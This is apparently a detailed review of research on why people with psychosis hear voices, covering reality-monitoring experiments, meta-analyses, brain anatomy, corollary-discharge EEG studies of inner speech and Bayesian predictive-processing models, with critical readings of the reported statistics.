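*Reality monitoring and psychotic hallucinations* (Bentall, Baker and Havers, 1991) compared reality monitoring in 22 patients with schizophrenia who were hearing voices at the time, 16 patients with delusions who had never hallucinated, and 22 healthy people, mostly nurses. Only one earlier study had tested reality monitoring in people who hallucinate. The deluded patients make the comparison informative because they were also psychotic and most took antipsychotic drugs.

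The experimenter read out 16 clues for participants to answer, such as "Think of a fruit beginning with T", mixed with 16 complete statements for them only to repeat, such as "A country – Norway". Half of the items in each set were common and half were unusual, on the assumption that finding an unusual answer takes more effort. In an unexpected test a week later, participants heard their own answers, the experimenter's words and eight new words. They called each one "mine", "given" or "new", guessing when unsure.

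Effort should help people recognise an answer as their own, and it did for the two comparison groups. The table shows the share of their own answers that participants later attributed to the experimenter.

| | Hallucinating patients | Deluded patients | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard answers | 26% | 10% | 8% |
| Easy answers | 31% | 26% | 26% |

The hallucinating patients did about as well overall as the deluded patients, and both groups did worse than the healthy one. As Bentall had predicted, the hallucinating patients differed in the kind of mistake they made, externalising their answers to hard clues more than twice as often as either comparison group. Each person had eight hard clues, so they externalised about two words each, compared with one or fewer in each of the other groups.

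The result is weaker than the paper suggests. It reports a p-value of .003 for the supporting test, but the F value it gives (3.62) corresponds to a p-value of about .03. The groups did not differ reliably on easy answers. Bentall and colleagues accept that this may be because hallucinating patients fail to use effort as a cue, or because everyone made too many errors on easy answers for a difference to show.

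Two results do not fit a pure externalising bias. Hallucinating patients called 18% of the experimenter's easy words their own, compared with 8% for deluded patients and 9% for healthy people, though Bentall and colleagues report no test of this difference. Hallucinating patients also credited new words to the experimenter no more often than healthy people did (20% against 22%), although a general tendency to attribute words to others should have raised this number too.

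### What the pooled studies show

Waters, Woodward and colleagues (2012) later combined many such studies in *Self-recognition deficits in schizophrenia patients with auditory hallucinations*. They found that patients with schizophrenia are worse than other people at recognising their own actions and words, particularly if they hear voices. The results were very similar across types of action, delays and designs. Neuroscience Research Australia (NeuRA), a research institute that grades such evidence, reports in *Metacognition* (2022) that patients who hear voices have a medium-sized deficit in recognising their own items compared with other patients, but no deficit in recognising new ones.

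Brookwell, Bentall and Varese (2013), in *Externalizing biases and hallucinations in source-monitoring, self-monitoring and signal detection studies*, analysed only hallucinations. Across 15 clinical studies, they found moderate to large differences in externalising between 240 patients who hallucinated and 249 who did not. The differences were robust in source-monitoring tests and in tests of hearing faint sounds, but not in tests where people judge their own speech as they produce it. Brookwell and colleagues attributed this last result to the small number of studies.

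*Understanding source monitoring subtypes and their relation to psychosis*, by Damiani, Donadeo and colleagues, is the most detailed analysis, with 44 studies, 1,566 patients and 1,175 controls. It reports standardised mean differences (SMDs), which divide the difference between two group averages by the standard deviation. Patients did worse than controls overall, with an SMD of 0.458, so the average patient scored below about two thirds of controls. The table gives the differences in errors, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. Positive numbers mean the first group made more errors.

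| Type of error | Patients against controls | Hallucinating against non-hallucinating patients |
|---|---|---|
| Externalising | 0.41 (0.31 to 0.51) | 0.41 (0.17 to 0.65) |
| Internalising | 0.37 (0.27 to 0.48) | 0.17 (−0.05 to 0.39) |
| Confusing two internal sources | 0.51 (0.32 to 0.71) | 0.29 (−0.04 to 0.62) |
| Confusing two external sources | 0.40 (0.23 to 0.57) | 0.08 (−0.19 to 0.35) |
| Errors on imagined items | 0.69 (0.49 to 0.89) | 0.49 (0.16 to 0.82) |
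| Errors on heard items | 0.42 (0.29 to 0.55) | 0.28 (0.03 to 0.52) |

Patients make more errors of every kind than healthy people, and they internalise nearly as much as they externalise, so they seem to have a general difficulty identifying sources. Comparisons between patients fit Bentall's prediction much better, since only externalising, imagined items and heard items distinguish those who hallucinate from those who do not.

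Damiani and colleagues conclude that the two patient groups differ specifically in externalising, but their results do not quite establish this. The interval for externalising excludes zero and the one for internalising just includes it, which does not show that the two effects differ. Assuming the two estimates are independent, the difference between them is 0.24, with an interval from about −0.08 to 0.57. The imagined-item result (printed as 0.498 in the abstract, but 0.489 elsewhere in the paper) comes from three studies with 127 patients. It also overlaps with the externalising result, because the last two rows of the table classify the same errors by type of stimulus.

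Studies with striking results may also be easier to publish. Damiani and colleagues found signs of this for externalising, and their correction lowered the difference from 0.41 to 0.37. The effect is real but modest. A randomly chosen hallucinating patient would have a higher externalising score than a randomly chosen non-hallucinating patient only about 61% of the time. In the 22 studies that reported the share of patients who hallucinated, the size of the deficit did not depend on that share.

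Damiani, Cavicchioli and colleagues (2023), in *The noise in our brain*, found lower signal detection sensitivity in patients than in controls, with a difference of −0.65. The difference in bias was almost as large (−0.59), but it rested on three studies and was not statistically reliable. Patients as a group are therefore worse at telling sources apart, but it remains unclear whether they also favour one answer. Externalising by hallucinating patients seems most plausibly to be a bias of this kind, in addition to the general difficulty, though few studies have measured both sensitivity and bias in the same patients.

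### People prone to hallucinations, people at risk and people who dissociate

If externalising causes voices, it should also appear in people who hear voices but have no disorder. Garrison and colleagues screened 677 adults with a questionnaire and gave the word-pair test to 25 people with high hallucination-proneness and 22 with low. The two groups were about equally accurate at telling seen words from imagined ones (84% and 85%) and at remembering who had spoken (93% and 92%). Both groups externalised more than they internalised, but this bias was not reliably stronger in the hallucination-prone group. In a second experiment, 124 people judged whether they had said words aloud or silently, and hallucination-proneness did not predict how well they did.

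Garrison and colleagues argue that their effects were too small for sample size to explain the null result. Their argument is convincing for overall accuracy but less so for externalising. The hallucination-prone group externalised slightly more on seen-or-imagined trials (a difference of 0.29), and with 47 people a rough confidence interval is −0.3 to 0.9. That interval includes the difference of 0.41 found between patient groups, so the experiment could have missed a difference of that size.

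Earlier findings also conflict. Larøi and colleagues found in 2004 that hallucination-prone students were more likely to attribute their own words to the experimenter, but McKague and colleagues found no such effect in 2012. Brookwell and colleagues reported moderate to large effects across studies of non-clinical samples, but Garrison and colleagues note that only three of those studies tested source monitoring, and only one had been published.

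The participants were mostly young people who had perhaps once heard their name in an empty room. Very few would have heard the frequent, complex voices that some healthy people hear for years. Garrison and colleagues suggest that a reality-monitoring fault could contribute to complex voices in both patients and non-patients without contributing to brief, occasional ones. The null result is therefore stronger evidence against a simple continuum from everyday unusual experiences to psychosis than against Bentall's explanation of voices in patients.

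People at raised risk of psychosis who have not developed it also do worse than controls. The pooled difference is g = −0.44 (g is similar to the SMD), about as large as in patients. A patient's poor score could be a result of antipsychotic drugs, which could slow her down, or of years of hearing voices, which could make her reasonably doubt which words are her own. People at risk have had less exposure to both, so the deficit probably starts before the illness is established. But a general deficit in source monitoring is not the same as a tendency to externalise, and most people at raised risk do not go on to hear voices regularly.

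Dissociation, in which people feel detached from themselves, their surroundings or their memories, also alters the sense of reality. *Reality monitoring across disorders of reality* (2026) compares it with psychosis. The review includes four studies of dissociation with 482 participants in total, and its abstract gives a pooled correlation of −0.013 between dissociation and reality monitoring, with a confidence interval from −0.22 to −0.04. Since −0.013 lies outside that interval, the intended figure is almost certainly −0.13, the interval's midpoint. The width of the interval is also about right for a sample of that size. If the correlation were really −0.013, the interval would run from about −0.10 to 0.08 and the result would not be significant.

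Even at −0.13, dissociation would account for less than 2% of the variation in scores. *Misattributing the Source of Self-Generated Representations Related to Dissociative and Psychotic Symptoms* reports a somewhat stronger correlation of −0.24, but only for words participants had produced themselves. Participants with gaps in memory or a tendency to become absorbed in things were more likely to credit their own words to the experimenter, but those with derealisation were not. This suggests that feeling the world is unreal and misjudging where a word came from are separate problems. The 2026 review found no studies of patients with dissociative disorders and none that measured externalising, so it cannot show whether dissociation and psychosis share the same fault. For psychosis, its narrative part reports a robust externalising bias in clinical samples and mixed results in subclinical ones.

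### Whether general cognitive impairment explains the errors

Schizophrenia impairs memory generally. The meta-analysis *Memory Impairment in Schizophrenia* found that patients have a large deficit in recall and a smaller one in recognition. Achim and Weiss, in *No evidence for a differential deficit of reality monitoring in schizophrenia*, pooled studies of associative memory, which is memory for the links between things. They found no evidence that reality monitoring is more impaired in patients than other kinds of associative memory. On their account, poor source memory would result from a general memory impairment.

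Differences in general ability could explain much of the gap between patients and healthy people in these studies. Damiani and colleagues write that more than 60% of the studies they reviewed matched patients and controls by IQ, but the scores they list do not support this. Controls scored higher in 23 of the 24 studies with scores for both groups, and by ten points or more in 11. Damiani and colleagues may have confused measuring IQ with matching by it, since 59% of the studies measured IQ.

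General memory impairment less easily explains the difference between patients who hallucinate and those who do not. *Memory Impairment in Schizophrenia* found that the size of the memory deficit did not depend on positive symptoms, which include hallucinations and delusions. Bentall's hallucinating patients were as accurate overall as his deluded patients but still externalised more. However, Seal, Crowe and Cheung argued in 1997 that lower verbal intelligence and poorer verbal memory might explain the source errors of people who hear voices. Their concern is reasonable, because few studies adjust for verbal ability and the difference between patient groups is not large.

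Some patients have a problem limited to reality monitoring. Simons and colleagues surveyed 20 studies with 700 patients and 505 controls. Patients had impaired reality monitoring in 19 of them, and in four they recognised old items as well as controls did. In three of those four, the impairment was mainly or entirely a tendency to mistake internal items for external ones, known as externalising. All five studies that compared externalising in patients with and without hallucinations found more of it in those with hallucinations. *Reality monitoring impairment in schizophrenia reflects specific prefrontal cortex dysfunction* tested more directly whether the problem is specific to reality monitoring, by comparing it with working memory in the same patients, and concluded that different faults underlie the two.

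General impairment probably explains much of the difference between patients and healthy people, and Achim and Weiss may well be right about that comparison, but it does not explain well why hallucinating patients err in one direction. Poor reality monitoring is also not enough to cause hallucinations. Simons and colleagues point out that older adults and people with autism can have it without hallucinating. Nor is it specific to one diagnosis, since *The Reality Monitoring Deficit as a Common Neuropsychological Correlate* describes it as shared by schizophrenic and affective psychosis.

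### The prefrontal cortex, the paracingulate sulcus and the auditory cortex

The medial anterior prefrontal cortex, at the very front of the brain near the midline, responds most consistently of any brain region during reality-monitoring tests. Simons and colleagues review experiments in which its activity differed depending on whether people were remembering something they had generated (such as the missing word in "bacon and …") or something external (such as where on a screen a word had appeared). The difference appeared with words, faces and objects, and did not depend on which task was harder. Healthy people with less activity in this region were more likely to say they had seen words they had only imagined.

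Patients with schizophrenia have less activity in this area during such tests. Simons and colleagues cite two studies of this, and Damiani and colleagues, in their 2023 analysis, cite three in which the area did not respond when patients recognised things they had generated themselves. *Neural Correlates of Aberrant Salience and Source Monitoring in Schizophrenia*, a review that includes 11 source-monitoring studies, describes patients with active voices who wrongly attributed more items to an external source than patients who had never heard voices.

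Anatomy may also contribute. The paracingulate sulcus is a fold in the medial frontal cortex that forms late in pregnancy. It varies a great deal between people and is prominent in about half of the population. Healthy adults who lack it on both sides of the brain are less accurate at reality monitoring than those with a prominent fold on at least one side. Among people with schizophrenia, it is shorter in those who have hallucinated than in those who have not, whichever sense the hallucinations involve. Because the fold forms some twenty years before the illness begins, this difference is unlikely to result from hearing voices or taking drugs.

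A short fold can only be one contributor, however, because about half of all people lack a prominent one and only a small minority hear voices regularly. The researchers also don't know why the fold matters. Simons and colleagues suggest that a short fold reflects weaker connections between the medial prefrontal cortex and sensory areas. They leave open why poor monitoring goes with less activity in the medial prefrontal cortex but a greater volume of cortex around the fold.

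Other evidence concerns the signals being monitored. The superior temporal gyrus, a strip of cortex along the side of the brain that processes speech, is active while people hallucinate voices. Damiani and colleagues cite studies in which it was more active in patients than in controls during source-monitoring tests. It also has spontaneous bursts of activity in healthy people who sit in silence. Combining both kinds of evidence, Simons and colleagues propose that a healthy person's prefrontal cortex attributes such a burst to her own mind, so she experiences an imagined voice at most. In a patient, they suggest, the burst is stronger and the prefrontal cortex weaker, so she hears somebody speak. In a healthy voice-hearer, monitoring may work normally, but the burst may be so intense or unusual, perhaps after trauma or exhaustion, that she mistakes it for a real voice.

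This proposal would explain why hallucination-prone people can have normal test scores and why people with poor scores need not hallucinate. However, it allows so many combinations that it is difficult to refute unless researchers measure both monitoring and sensory activity in the same people. For example, a group with poor monitoring and quiet sensory areas should not hear voices, and a group with overactive sensory areas should hear them more often if their monitoring is also poor. Scans taken during a memory test on one day and while hearing voices on another don't show whether these predictions are right.

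### Training and brain stimulation

If poor reality monitoring causes voices, improving it should reduce them. A trial would need to show both that patients got better at the reality monitoring test and that they heard fewer or less convincing voices. Almost all the evidence is about test performance.

Subramaniam and colleagues reported in 2012 that computerised cognitive training restored activity in the brain regions that support reality monitoring in patients with schizophrenia. Simons and colleagues consider this a partial improvement and call for replication in larger samples. They also cite a study in which Mammarella and colleagues applied a weak random electrical current over the medial prefrontal cortex of older adults before a reality-monitoring task. Simons and colleagues regard both studies as preliminary. Brunelin and colleagues reported in 2006 that repeated low-frequency magnetic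 pulses improved source monitoring in patients who hallucinate.

None of these results establishes that better monitoring reduces hallucinations. Simons and colleagues list it as an open question whether such interventions can reduce hallucinations. Brookwell and colleagues recommended in 2013 that researchers explore treatments aimed at externalising, which implies that none was established at the time.

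Even if voices and test scores improved together, the cause would still be uncertain. Magnetic pulses might quieten overactive auditory areas, which would reduce voices directly and give the patient less to misjudge. Training also involves hours of attention, company and practice at concentrating, any of which might help a distressed patient. A better trial would compare reality-monitoring training with equally demanding training in something else, and measure source errors and voices every few weeks. If voices declined only in patients whose externalising had declined first, this would be much better evidence that externalising contributes to voices than any of the comparisons between groups.

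### Do errors of memory show anything about errors of perception?

A patient who says that the experimenter supplied the word "tomato" is misremembering something that happened a week ago, whereas somebody who hears his absent neighbour threaten him is mistaken during the experience itself. The patient presumably knew at the time that she was answering the clue. In Garrison's version of the test, she even says the missing word aloud, so "imagined" only means that it was not on the screen. The memory error may also be little more than a guess, since Bentall and colleagues told participants to guess when unsure, but many patients find their voices as vivid as real ones.

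This is a serious objection to using source memory as evidence about hallucinations. One reply is that people use the same kinds of evidence to judge the source of past and current experiences. Damiani and colleagues define source monitoring to cover both, and a person who gives too little weight to signs of their own effort might do so in either case. Simons and colleagues acknowledge that this shared process is an assumption. Waters and colleagues found similar results at different delays, which supports the assumption somewhat, because a problem with memory alone should get worse with time.

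Direct evidence is scarce, as only six of the tasks in the 44 studies that Damiani and colleagues analysed asked for a judgement at the time rather than from memory. In two of those studies, Johns and colleagues altered the pitch of participants' voices as they spoke. This made everyone worse at recognising their own voice, with the largest effect in patients who hallucinated, followed by other patients and then controls. But Brookwell and colleagues found no robust effect when they pooled studies of this kind. They did find one in tests of hearing faint sounds, which also ask for a judgement at the time, but predictive processing can explain that result equally well.

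The brain evidence also does not establish that a single mechanism handles judgements about both memories and current signals. The memory tests implicate the medial prefrontal cortex, while the experiments on imagined gratings by Dijkstra and her colleagues, which concern a current signal, implicate the fusiform gyrus and the anterior insula. These areas could belong to one network, and the tasks differ in more than timing. Still, a single mechanism would probably produce more overlap.

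Another reply is that the error could occur when the word enters memory. If a patient's own answer already felt alien as it came to mind, she would store it without a record of her own effort and later take it for somebody else's. Her memory error would then result from an error about a current experience. A researcher could not distinguish this from a mistake at retrieval using only her answers a week later, and would have to ask her about the word both as she produces it and afterwards.

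Memory errors may also lead people to report hallucinations they did not have. For example, a man might imagine his neighbour insulting him at night and remember it in the morning as something he heard. He would then report a voice, and might come to believe in it. Clinicians usually ask about voices after the event, so some reports could arise this way. Memory errors cannot explain why some patients report a voice while they are hearing it.

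## Hearing one's own inner speech as someone else's

To explain voices while patients are hearing them, a theory needs a mechanism that works as the person speaks or thinks. One comes from research on movement, which shows that the brain can often recognise the effects of its own actions as they happen.

### How the brain dampens the sound of its own speech

When a woman says "hello", areas towards the front of her brain plan the word and send a command to her mouth, tongue and larynx. A copy of that command, called a corollary discharge, goes to sensory areas. *A primer on corollary discharges* (Whitford and Ford, 2026) describes what probably happens next. The brain uses the copy to predict how her "hello" will sound, and compares the prediction with the sound that reaches her ears. If they match, her auditory cortex responds weakly and the brain treats the sound as her own. If they differ,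 the response stays strong, and the brain can use the mismatch to correct how she speaks next time.

Intracranial recordings in humans trace the copy to the ventral premotor cortex, but where the comparison happens is still speculative. Some researchers call the copy an "efference copy", while others avoid that term because the signal can start at several stages of planning a movement and need not be an exact copy.

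Many animals have the same mechanism. In crickets, a single nerve cell dampens hearing while the animal chirps. In several species, the dampening disappears if an experimenter distorts the animal's own call, so the signal must carry information about what the call should sound like. Touch works in a similar way, and *Embodied Predictions, Agency, and Psychosis* (Leptourgos and Corlett, 2020) gives the example that people cannot tickle themselves.

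The prediction could fail to arrive, arrive late, or be of the wrong sound. In each case, the woman's auditory cortex would respond to her own "hello" much as it responds to somebody else's. Telling these faults apart requires an experiment that varies whether the sound matches the prediction.

### From movement to thought

The psychiatrist Irwin Feinberg extended this idea to thinking in 1978. The nineteenth-century neurologist Hughlings Jackson had called thinking our most complex motor act, and Feinberg suggested that thoughts also have corollary discharges. In *Corollary Discharge, Hallucinations, and Dreaming* (2010), he stressed that much normal mental experience also comes from the brain's own activity. On his account, a hallucination is pathological because the person perceives that activity as coming from the environment. In a letter to Psychiatric Times, he speculated that the fault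 might arise while the brain reorganises itself in adolescence, which would fit the usual age of onset.

The psychologist Chris Frith proposed that delusions of control, in which a patient moves his arm and feels that somebody else moved it, come from a fault in comparing predicted with actual sensation. The same fault in inner speech would make a patient's silent words seem to be another person's. Thought echo, in which patients hear their own thoughts spoken aloud, is the symptom that fits this theory best.

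In the mid-twentieth century, researchers noticed that some patients moved their lips or whispered while hallucinating, and suggested that they were hearing their own faint speech. According to *Auditory verbal hallucinations result from combinatoric associations of multiple neural events*, this older theory was short-lived because blocking the whispering did not relieve the voices. But *Prediction error, ketamine and psychosis* reports that opening the mouth wide may reduce them. If it does, the inner-speech theory can also explain the effect, since an open mouth could disturb the motor processes involved in silent speech.

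### The N1 response to spoken words

Researchers usually measure the dampening with electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity at the scalp. About a tenth of a second after a sound begins, the recording shows a negative dip called the N1 or N100, which is larger for louder sounds. Judith Ford, Daniel Mathalon and their colleagues developed a talking task in which participants repeatedly say a syllable such as "ah" and later listen to a recording of themselves. Healthy people have a smaller N1 while talking than while listening, a difference called N1 suppression.

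Ford, Mathalon and colleagues reported in 2001 that patients with schizophrenia show less of this suppression. According to Whitford and Ford, more than a dozen studies have found the same reduction in patients and in young people at high risk of the illness. The difference between patients and healthy people therefore seems well established.

The link to voices is much less certain. Leptourgos and Corlett describe the evidence linking reduced suppression to more severe hallucinations as inconsistent, and several studies by Ford's group found no such relationship. Sonnelid, Boden and colleagues (2026), in *Corollary discharge dysfunction in auditory verbal hallucinations*, suspected that earlier studies had used rating scales that were too broad. They tested 14 patients who heard voices every day and 15 healthy people, and rated the voices on a detailed scale covering frequency, loudness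 and location. Average suppression was 0.10 microvolts in patients and 1.43 in healthy people, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.095). Patients with more severe voices had less suppression (r = −0.54, p = 0.047). With only 14 patients, the 95% confidence interval for that correlation runs from about −0.83 to −0.01, so the true correlation could be strong or close to zero.

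### Experiments on inner speech

Experiments with spoken words test a theory about inner speech only indirectly, so Ford and Mathalon asked people to imagine statements of the kind patients often hear, such as "That was really stupid", while speech sounds played. Healthy people had a smaller N1, an early brain response to sound, during inner speech than during passive listening, and patients did not. But the imagined words were not timed to the sounds, so the patients might have been paying less attention.

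Thomas Whitford and his colleagues solved the timing problem in *Neurophysiological evidence of efference copies to inner speech* (2017). Participants watch a line move across a screen towards a fixed mark. When the line reaches the mark, they silently say "ba" or "bi" and at the same moment hear one of these syllables through headphones, which may or may not match the one they are saying. In passive blocks, they only listen. In healthy people, inner speech reduces the N1 response to a matching syllable, but this effect disappears if the sound comes a few hundred milliseconds early or late.

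Whitford, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Corollary Discharge Dysfunction to Inner Speech*, used this task in Sydney and Hong Kong with 55 patients who currently heard voices, 44 who did not, and 43 healthy people. All the patients had schizophrenia or a related disorder. The table shows how each group's N1 changed relative to passive listening, in microvolts. The values are the midpoints of the published confidence intervals.

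| Group | Inner syllable matched the sound | Inner syllable differed from the sound |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy people | 0.7 smaller | 0.2 smaller (not significant) |
| Patients hearing voices | 1.4 larger | 0.4 larger (not significant) |
| Patients not hearing voices | 0.2 larger (not significant) | 1.3 smaller |

The healthy group showed the expected suppression, while patients who heard voices responded more strongly to sounds that matched their inner speech than to sounds that didn't. Whitford and colleagues had predicted that the other patients would resemble the healthy group, but they too responded more strongly to matching sounds. Whitford and colleagues suggest that this stronger response marks schizophrenia-spectrum disorders generally and leads to hearing voices when it is extreme.

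Their figures give that suggestion little support. The difference in response between matching and mismatching sounds was larger in the patients without voices (1.5 microvolts) than in those with voices (0.9), and it was unrelated to the severity of voices. The two patient groups differed by about 1.7 microvolts when the syllables did not match and by about 1.1 when they did, and a rough confidence interval for the smaller difference just reaches zero. Severity was also more strongly correlated with the response to mismatching sounds (−0.40) than with the response to matching ones (−0.22, or about 5% of the variation). Patients who hear voices may therefore respond more strongly than other patients to sounds during inner speech, whether or not they match.

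Poor engagement with the task is unlikely to explain the results, because a patient who was not producing the syllables would show the same response in every condition. Reduced attention is harder to rule out. Later parts of the brain response varied between conditions in healthy people but not in patients who heard voices, and Whitford and colleagues think these patients may have attended less to the sounds. Patients who heard voices also took higher doses of antipsychotic drugs on average, but dose did not predict the N1 differences.

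Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Impaired motor-to-sensory transformation mediates auditory hallucinations*, measured responses to sounds played while people prepared to speak aloud. They tested 20 patients who heard voices and 20 who did not, and compared them with healthy people from an earlier study. On some trials participants knew only that they would have to speak, and on others they knew which syllable to say. Preparing to speak without knowing the syllable dampened the response in healthy people but in neither patient group. When they knew the syllable, healthy people and patients who did not hear voices responded more strongly to hearing it. Patients who heard voices instead responded more strongly to syllables they were not preparing, and this effect was larger in those with more severe voices (r = 0.56).

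Yang and colleagues conclude that hearing voices requires two faults, a missing dampening signal and a "noisy" copy of the speech plan that makes the auditory cortex sensitive to the wrong sounds. The large response to mismatching sounds in the 2025 study fits this conclusion. But a noisy copy should spread its effect across all the syllables, whereas their computer model fitted the data only when it boosted the unprepared syllables about eight times as much as the prepared one. They also adjusted the model to the same small sample they used it to explain. Healthy people in this task responded more strongly to the syllable they were preparing, while in Whitford's task they responded less strongly to the one they were silently saying. Timing may explain the difference, but neither a stronger nor a weaker response is normal in general.

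### Voices, music and noises

Many voices address the hearer as "you" or talk about "him" or "her". Second-person voices are not a serious problem for the theory, because people often address themselves as "you". A voice that comments on the hearer in the third person, with its own accent and opinions, is harder to explain as unrecognised inner speech.

The theory can allow for this if inner speech includes other people's words. Fernyhough expects voices to have a social structure insofar as they come from inner speech. *From Computation to the First-Person* suggests that a voice may acquire its identity gradually. A patient who hears a muffled insult might guess who said it, and then expect further insults from that person. This could explain how a voice becomes a character, although the explanation then depends heavily on expectation.

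Some patients hear music or unintelligible noises. Fernyhough mentions attempts to explain musical hallucinations as misattributed "inner music", which is plausible for a tune that somebody could hum. But a barking dog, a slamming door or a touch on the arm has no obvious motor command behind it. In one study of 22 patients with psychotic disorders who had visual hallucinations, 19 had hallucinations in several senses at once, most often a figure that talked to them and touched them. A fault in the copy of a speech command could explain the figure's words, but not its appearance or touch.

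The theory is therefore more convincing for some voices than for others. Whitford and colleagues had too few patients to compare types of voice, but they suspect that audible thoughts have the strongest link to inner speech. If that is right, the N1 abnormality should be largest in patients who hear their own thoughts aloud and smallest in those who hear music or noises.

### Reduced suppression without voices

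Patients who hear no voices also show abnormal suppression. Of the patients without current voices in the 2025 study, 28 had heard them in the past and 15 had not. The two groups' responses did not differ reliably, though both groups were small. Patients also have abnormal corollary discharge for eye and finger movements. Reduced suppression may therefore be part of schizophrenia, or of vulnerability to it, and lead to voices only when something else is also present.

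A constant fault would also lead to more misattribution than occurs. Patients recognise many of their silent thoughts as their own, and they normally know when they are talking, even though the N1 to their spoken voice is abnormal. *A new comparator account of auditory verbal hallucinations* proposes that the faulty predictions are sporadic. This would explain why voices come and go, but it makes the theory harder to test with the usual N1 studies, which average many trials and could hide occasional failures. Researchers would need to measure single trials, or record the same patients both when they are hearing voices and when they are not.

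### Why a missing signal does not make a thought audible

Inner speech makes no sound, so the brain has no incoming sensation to compare with its prediction. *Inner Speech* points out that it is therefore unclear what the brain would dampen. The new comparator account avoids this problem by having the brain compare the prediction with the words the person intended instead. If the prediction were too loud or too fast, for example, the person would not recognise the words as her own.

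That could explain why a thought seems alien, but not why anyone hears it. Patients with thought insertion feel that someone else has put a thought into their mind, but they don't necessarily hear a voice. *Fractured Phenomenologies* (Langland-Hassan, 2008) treats inserted thoughts and voices as related puzzles about how one's own thoughts can seem to be another person's. If the same fault causes both, something else must explain why voices are heard.

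*Inner Speech* raises the possibility that people experience the sound of their silent words because the brain predicts how those words would sound if spoken. *Mental imagery of speech* similarly suggests that patients can still simulate the sound of speech but fail to monitor where the simulation came from. This explanation is reasonable, but it creates a difficulty for the simplest version of the theory. If the prediction supplies the sound, losing the prediction should make inner speech fainter, not turn it into a voice. The theory has to assume that the prediction still produces the sound but no longer marks it as the person's own.

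Participants in the EEG experiments always heard a real syllable. The results therefore show how inner speech changes the response to an external sound, but not whether inner speech alone produces activity strong enough to seem like a voice.

### A missing cue or a badly weighted prediction

In the reality-monitoring explanation, the dampened response is a cue that a signal is one's own. Without it, reality monitoring depends on other cues, such as the signal's strength, and a strong inner voice may be mistaken for an external one. This externalising error would occur during the experience instead of in memory. Fernyhough notes that the inner-speech theory does not strictly require a fault in reality monitoring, since a person might also disown a thought because it conflicts with how she sees herself.

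In predictive processing, the copy of the motor command acts as a prior. *The Predictive Coding Account of Psychosis* describes one version, in which the brain gives too little precision to this prior and too much to the activity that encodes inner speech. The brain then treats inner speech like sensory evidence. This weak-prior account of voices is in tension with the more familiar claim that hallucinations come from priors that are too strong.

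Neither explanation predicted the larger N1 in patients who heard voices. If the only fault were a missing cue or prediction, a syllable that matched their inner speech should have evoked the same response as in passive listening. Inner speech must have increased the response, perhaps by combining with the real sound, as visual imagery seems to combine with faint pictures in the source-mixing model. A predictive-processing theorist could say instead that inner speech raised the precision of the sound it matched. The larger N1 is consistent with both possibilities.

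Leptourgos and Corlett try to reconcile the weak-prior and strong-prior accounts by proposing that the brain has two kinds of model. One predicts the effects of a person's own actions and gives an immediate feeling of having caused them. The other infers what caused a sensation, whether the person or something else in the world. If corollary discharge fails, the immediate feeling is missing and the brain compensates by relying more on its expectations about outside causes. This could also explain the puzzling finding that patients who feel controlled by others are more likely than other people to say that a stranger's hand on a screen is their own. These patients may lack the immediate feeling and judge from their other expectations instead.

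Whitford and colleagues consider this theory plausible but did not test it. If it is correct, the loss of suppression should come before the strong expectations. Researchers could check this by following young people at high risk of psychosis and measuring both several times before any voices begin.

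## How predictive processing explains hallucinations

A prior is weak or strong only relative to the sensory evidence that the brain combines it with. Predictive-processing theorists describe this balance with a formula from Bayesian statistics. Most of their disagreements about hallucinations concern which term in the formula is abnormal, and whether it is too large or too small.

### The weighted average

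Suppose the brain is estimating how much of a voice there is in a room, on a scale from 0 (silence) to 1 (a clear voice). It has an expectation, whose central value is the prior mean, and a signal from the ears. If the uncertainty in both follows the bell-shaped Gaussian distribution, the best estimate is an average weighted by precision:

estimate = (prior precision × prior mean + sensory precision × signal) / (prior precision + sensory precision)

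In the invented cases below, a person expects a voice (prior mean 1) in a silent room (signal 0). The precision of the resulting estimate is the sum of the precisions of the prior and the signal.

| | Prior precision | Sensory precision | Estimate | Precision of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable hearing | 1 | 4 | 0.2 | 5 |
| Strong prior | 4 | 1 | 0.8 | 5 |
| Ordinary prior, very poor hearing | 1 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 1.25 |

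For the person with reliable hearing, the silence mostly corrects the expectation. The other two both hear something close to a voice, because each has a prior four times as precise as the signal. But the person with poor hearing is much less certain of it, with a standard deviation of 0.89, compared with 0.45 for the person with the strong prior.

A report of a voice therefore does not show which precision is abnormal, but the person's response to further evidence might. Suppose the person with the strong prior and the person with poor hearing each turn on the light and see an empty room, which adds a signal of 0 with a precision of 4. The estimate falls to 0.44 for the first person and 0.19 for the second. Patients with psychosis often remain convinced that their voices are real despite such evidence, which fits a strong prior better, though beliefs they form about the voice afterwards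 could also explain their certainty.

Born and Bencomo (2021) write the same formula as the prior mean plus a gain multiplied by the prediction error, which is the signal minus the prior mean. The gain is the sensory precision divided by the total precision. For the person with reliable hearing, the prediction error is −1 and the gain is 0.8, so the estimate drops from 1 to 0.2. Because a more precise prior lowers the gain, "too strong a prior" and "too little weight on prediction errors" often describe the same fault.

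### Why expect a voice?

A precise prior produces a voice only if the person expects one. If they expect silence, a more precise prior makes them more likely to hear silence. Benrimoh, Parr and colleagues point out in *Active Inference and Auditory Hallucinations* that researchers supplied most of the priors in experiments on psychosis, which leaves open which priors cause voices in daily life. *The Predictive Coding Account of Psychosis* suggests that the auditory system has a strong prior for speech because speech matters so much to people, so noise in the auditory cortex tends to turn into words, much as people see faces in clouds. This would help explain why voices are so common in psychosis, but healthy people presumably have the same prior.

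The average also gives an estimate of 0.8 of a voice, but a patient usually either hears a voice or does not. Many models therefore use two categories, voice and no voice. For example, a man is 90% sure that somebody is about to speak, and then his ears register silence. If they register silence 90% of the time when nobody is speaking and 10% of the time when somebody is, his confidence in a voice falls to 50%. If those figures are 60% and 40%, it falls only to 86%.

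Benrimoh and colleagues built a model of this kind, in which a simulated person takes turns talking and listening. After speaking, she expects a reply. When she expected to hear a voice and treated her hearing as unreliable, she inferred a voice in silence. This might explain why many patients talk back to their voices. The simulation shows that the mechanism could work, but not that patients' brains use it.

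### Levels of prediction

The brain makes many such estimates at once, at different levels. Lower levels estimate simple features such as pitch, and higher levels estimate words, speakers and situations. According to *Perceiving is believing* (Fletcher and Frith, 2009), each level supplies priors to the one below and receives its prediction errors. If a level cannot remove an error by adjusting its estimate, the error passes up and the next level has to adjust. A woman who hears a thud upstairs may first take it for a pipe. If the next sound does not fit a pipe, she may conclude that the cat has knocked something over or, if she remembers that the cat is outside, that somebody is in the house.

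### Four accounts of the fault

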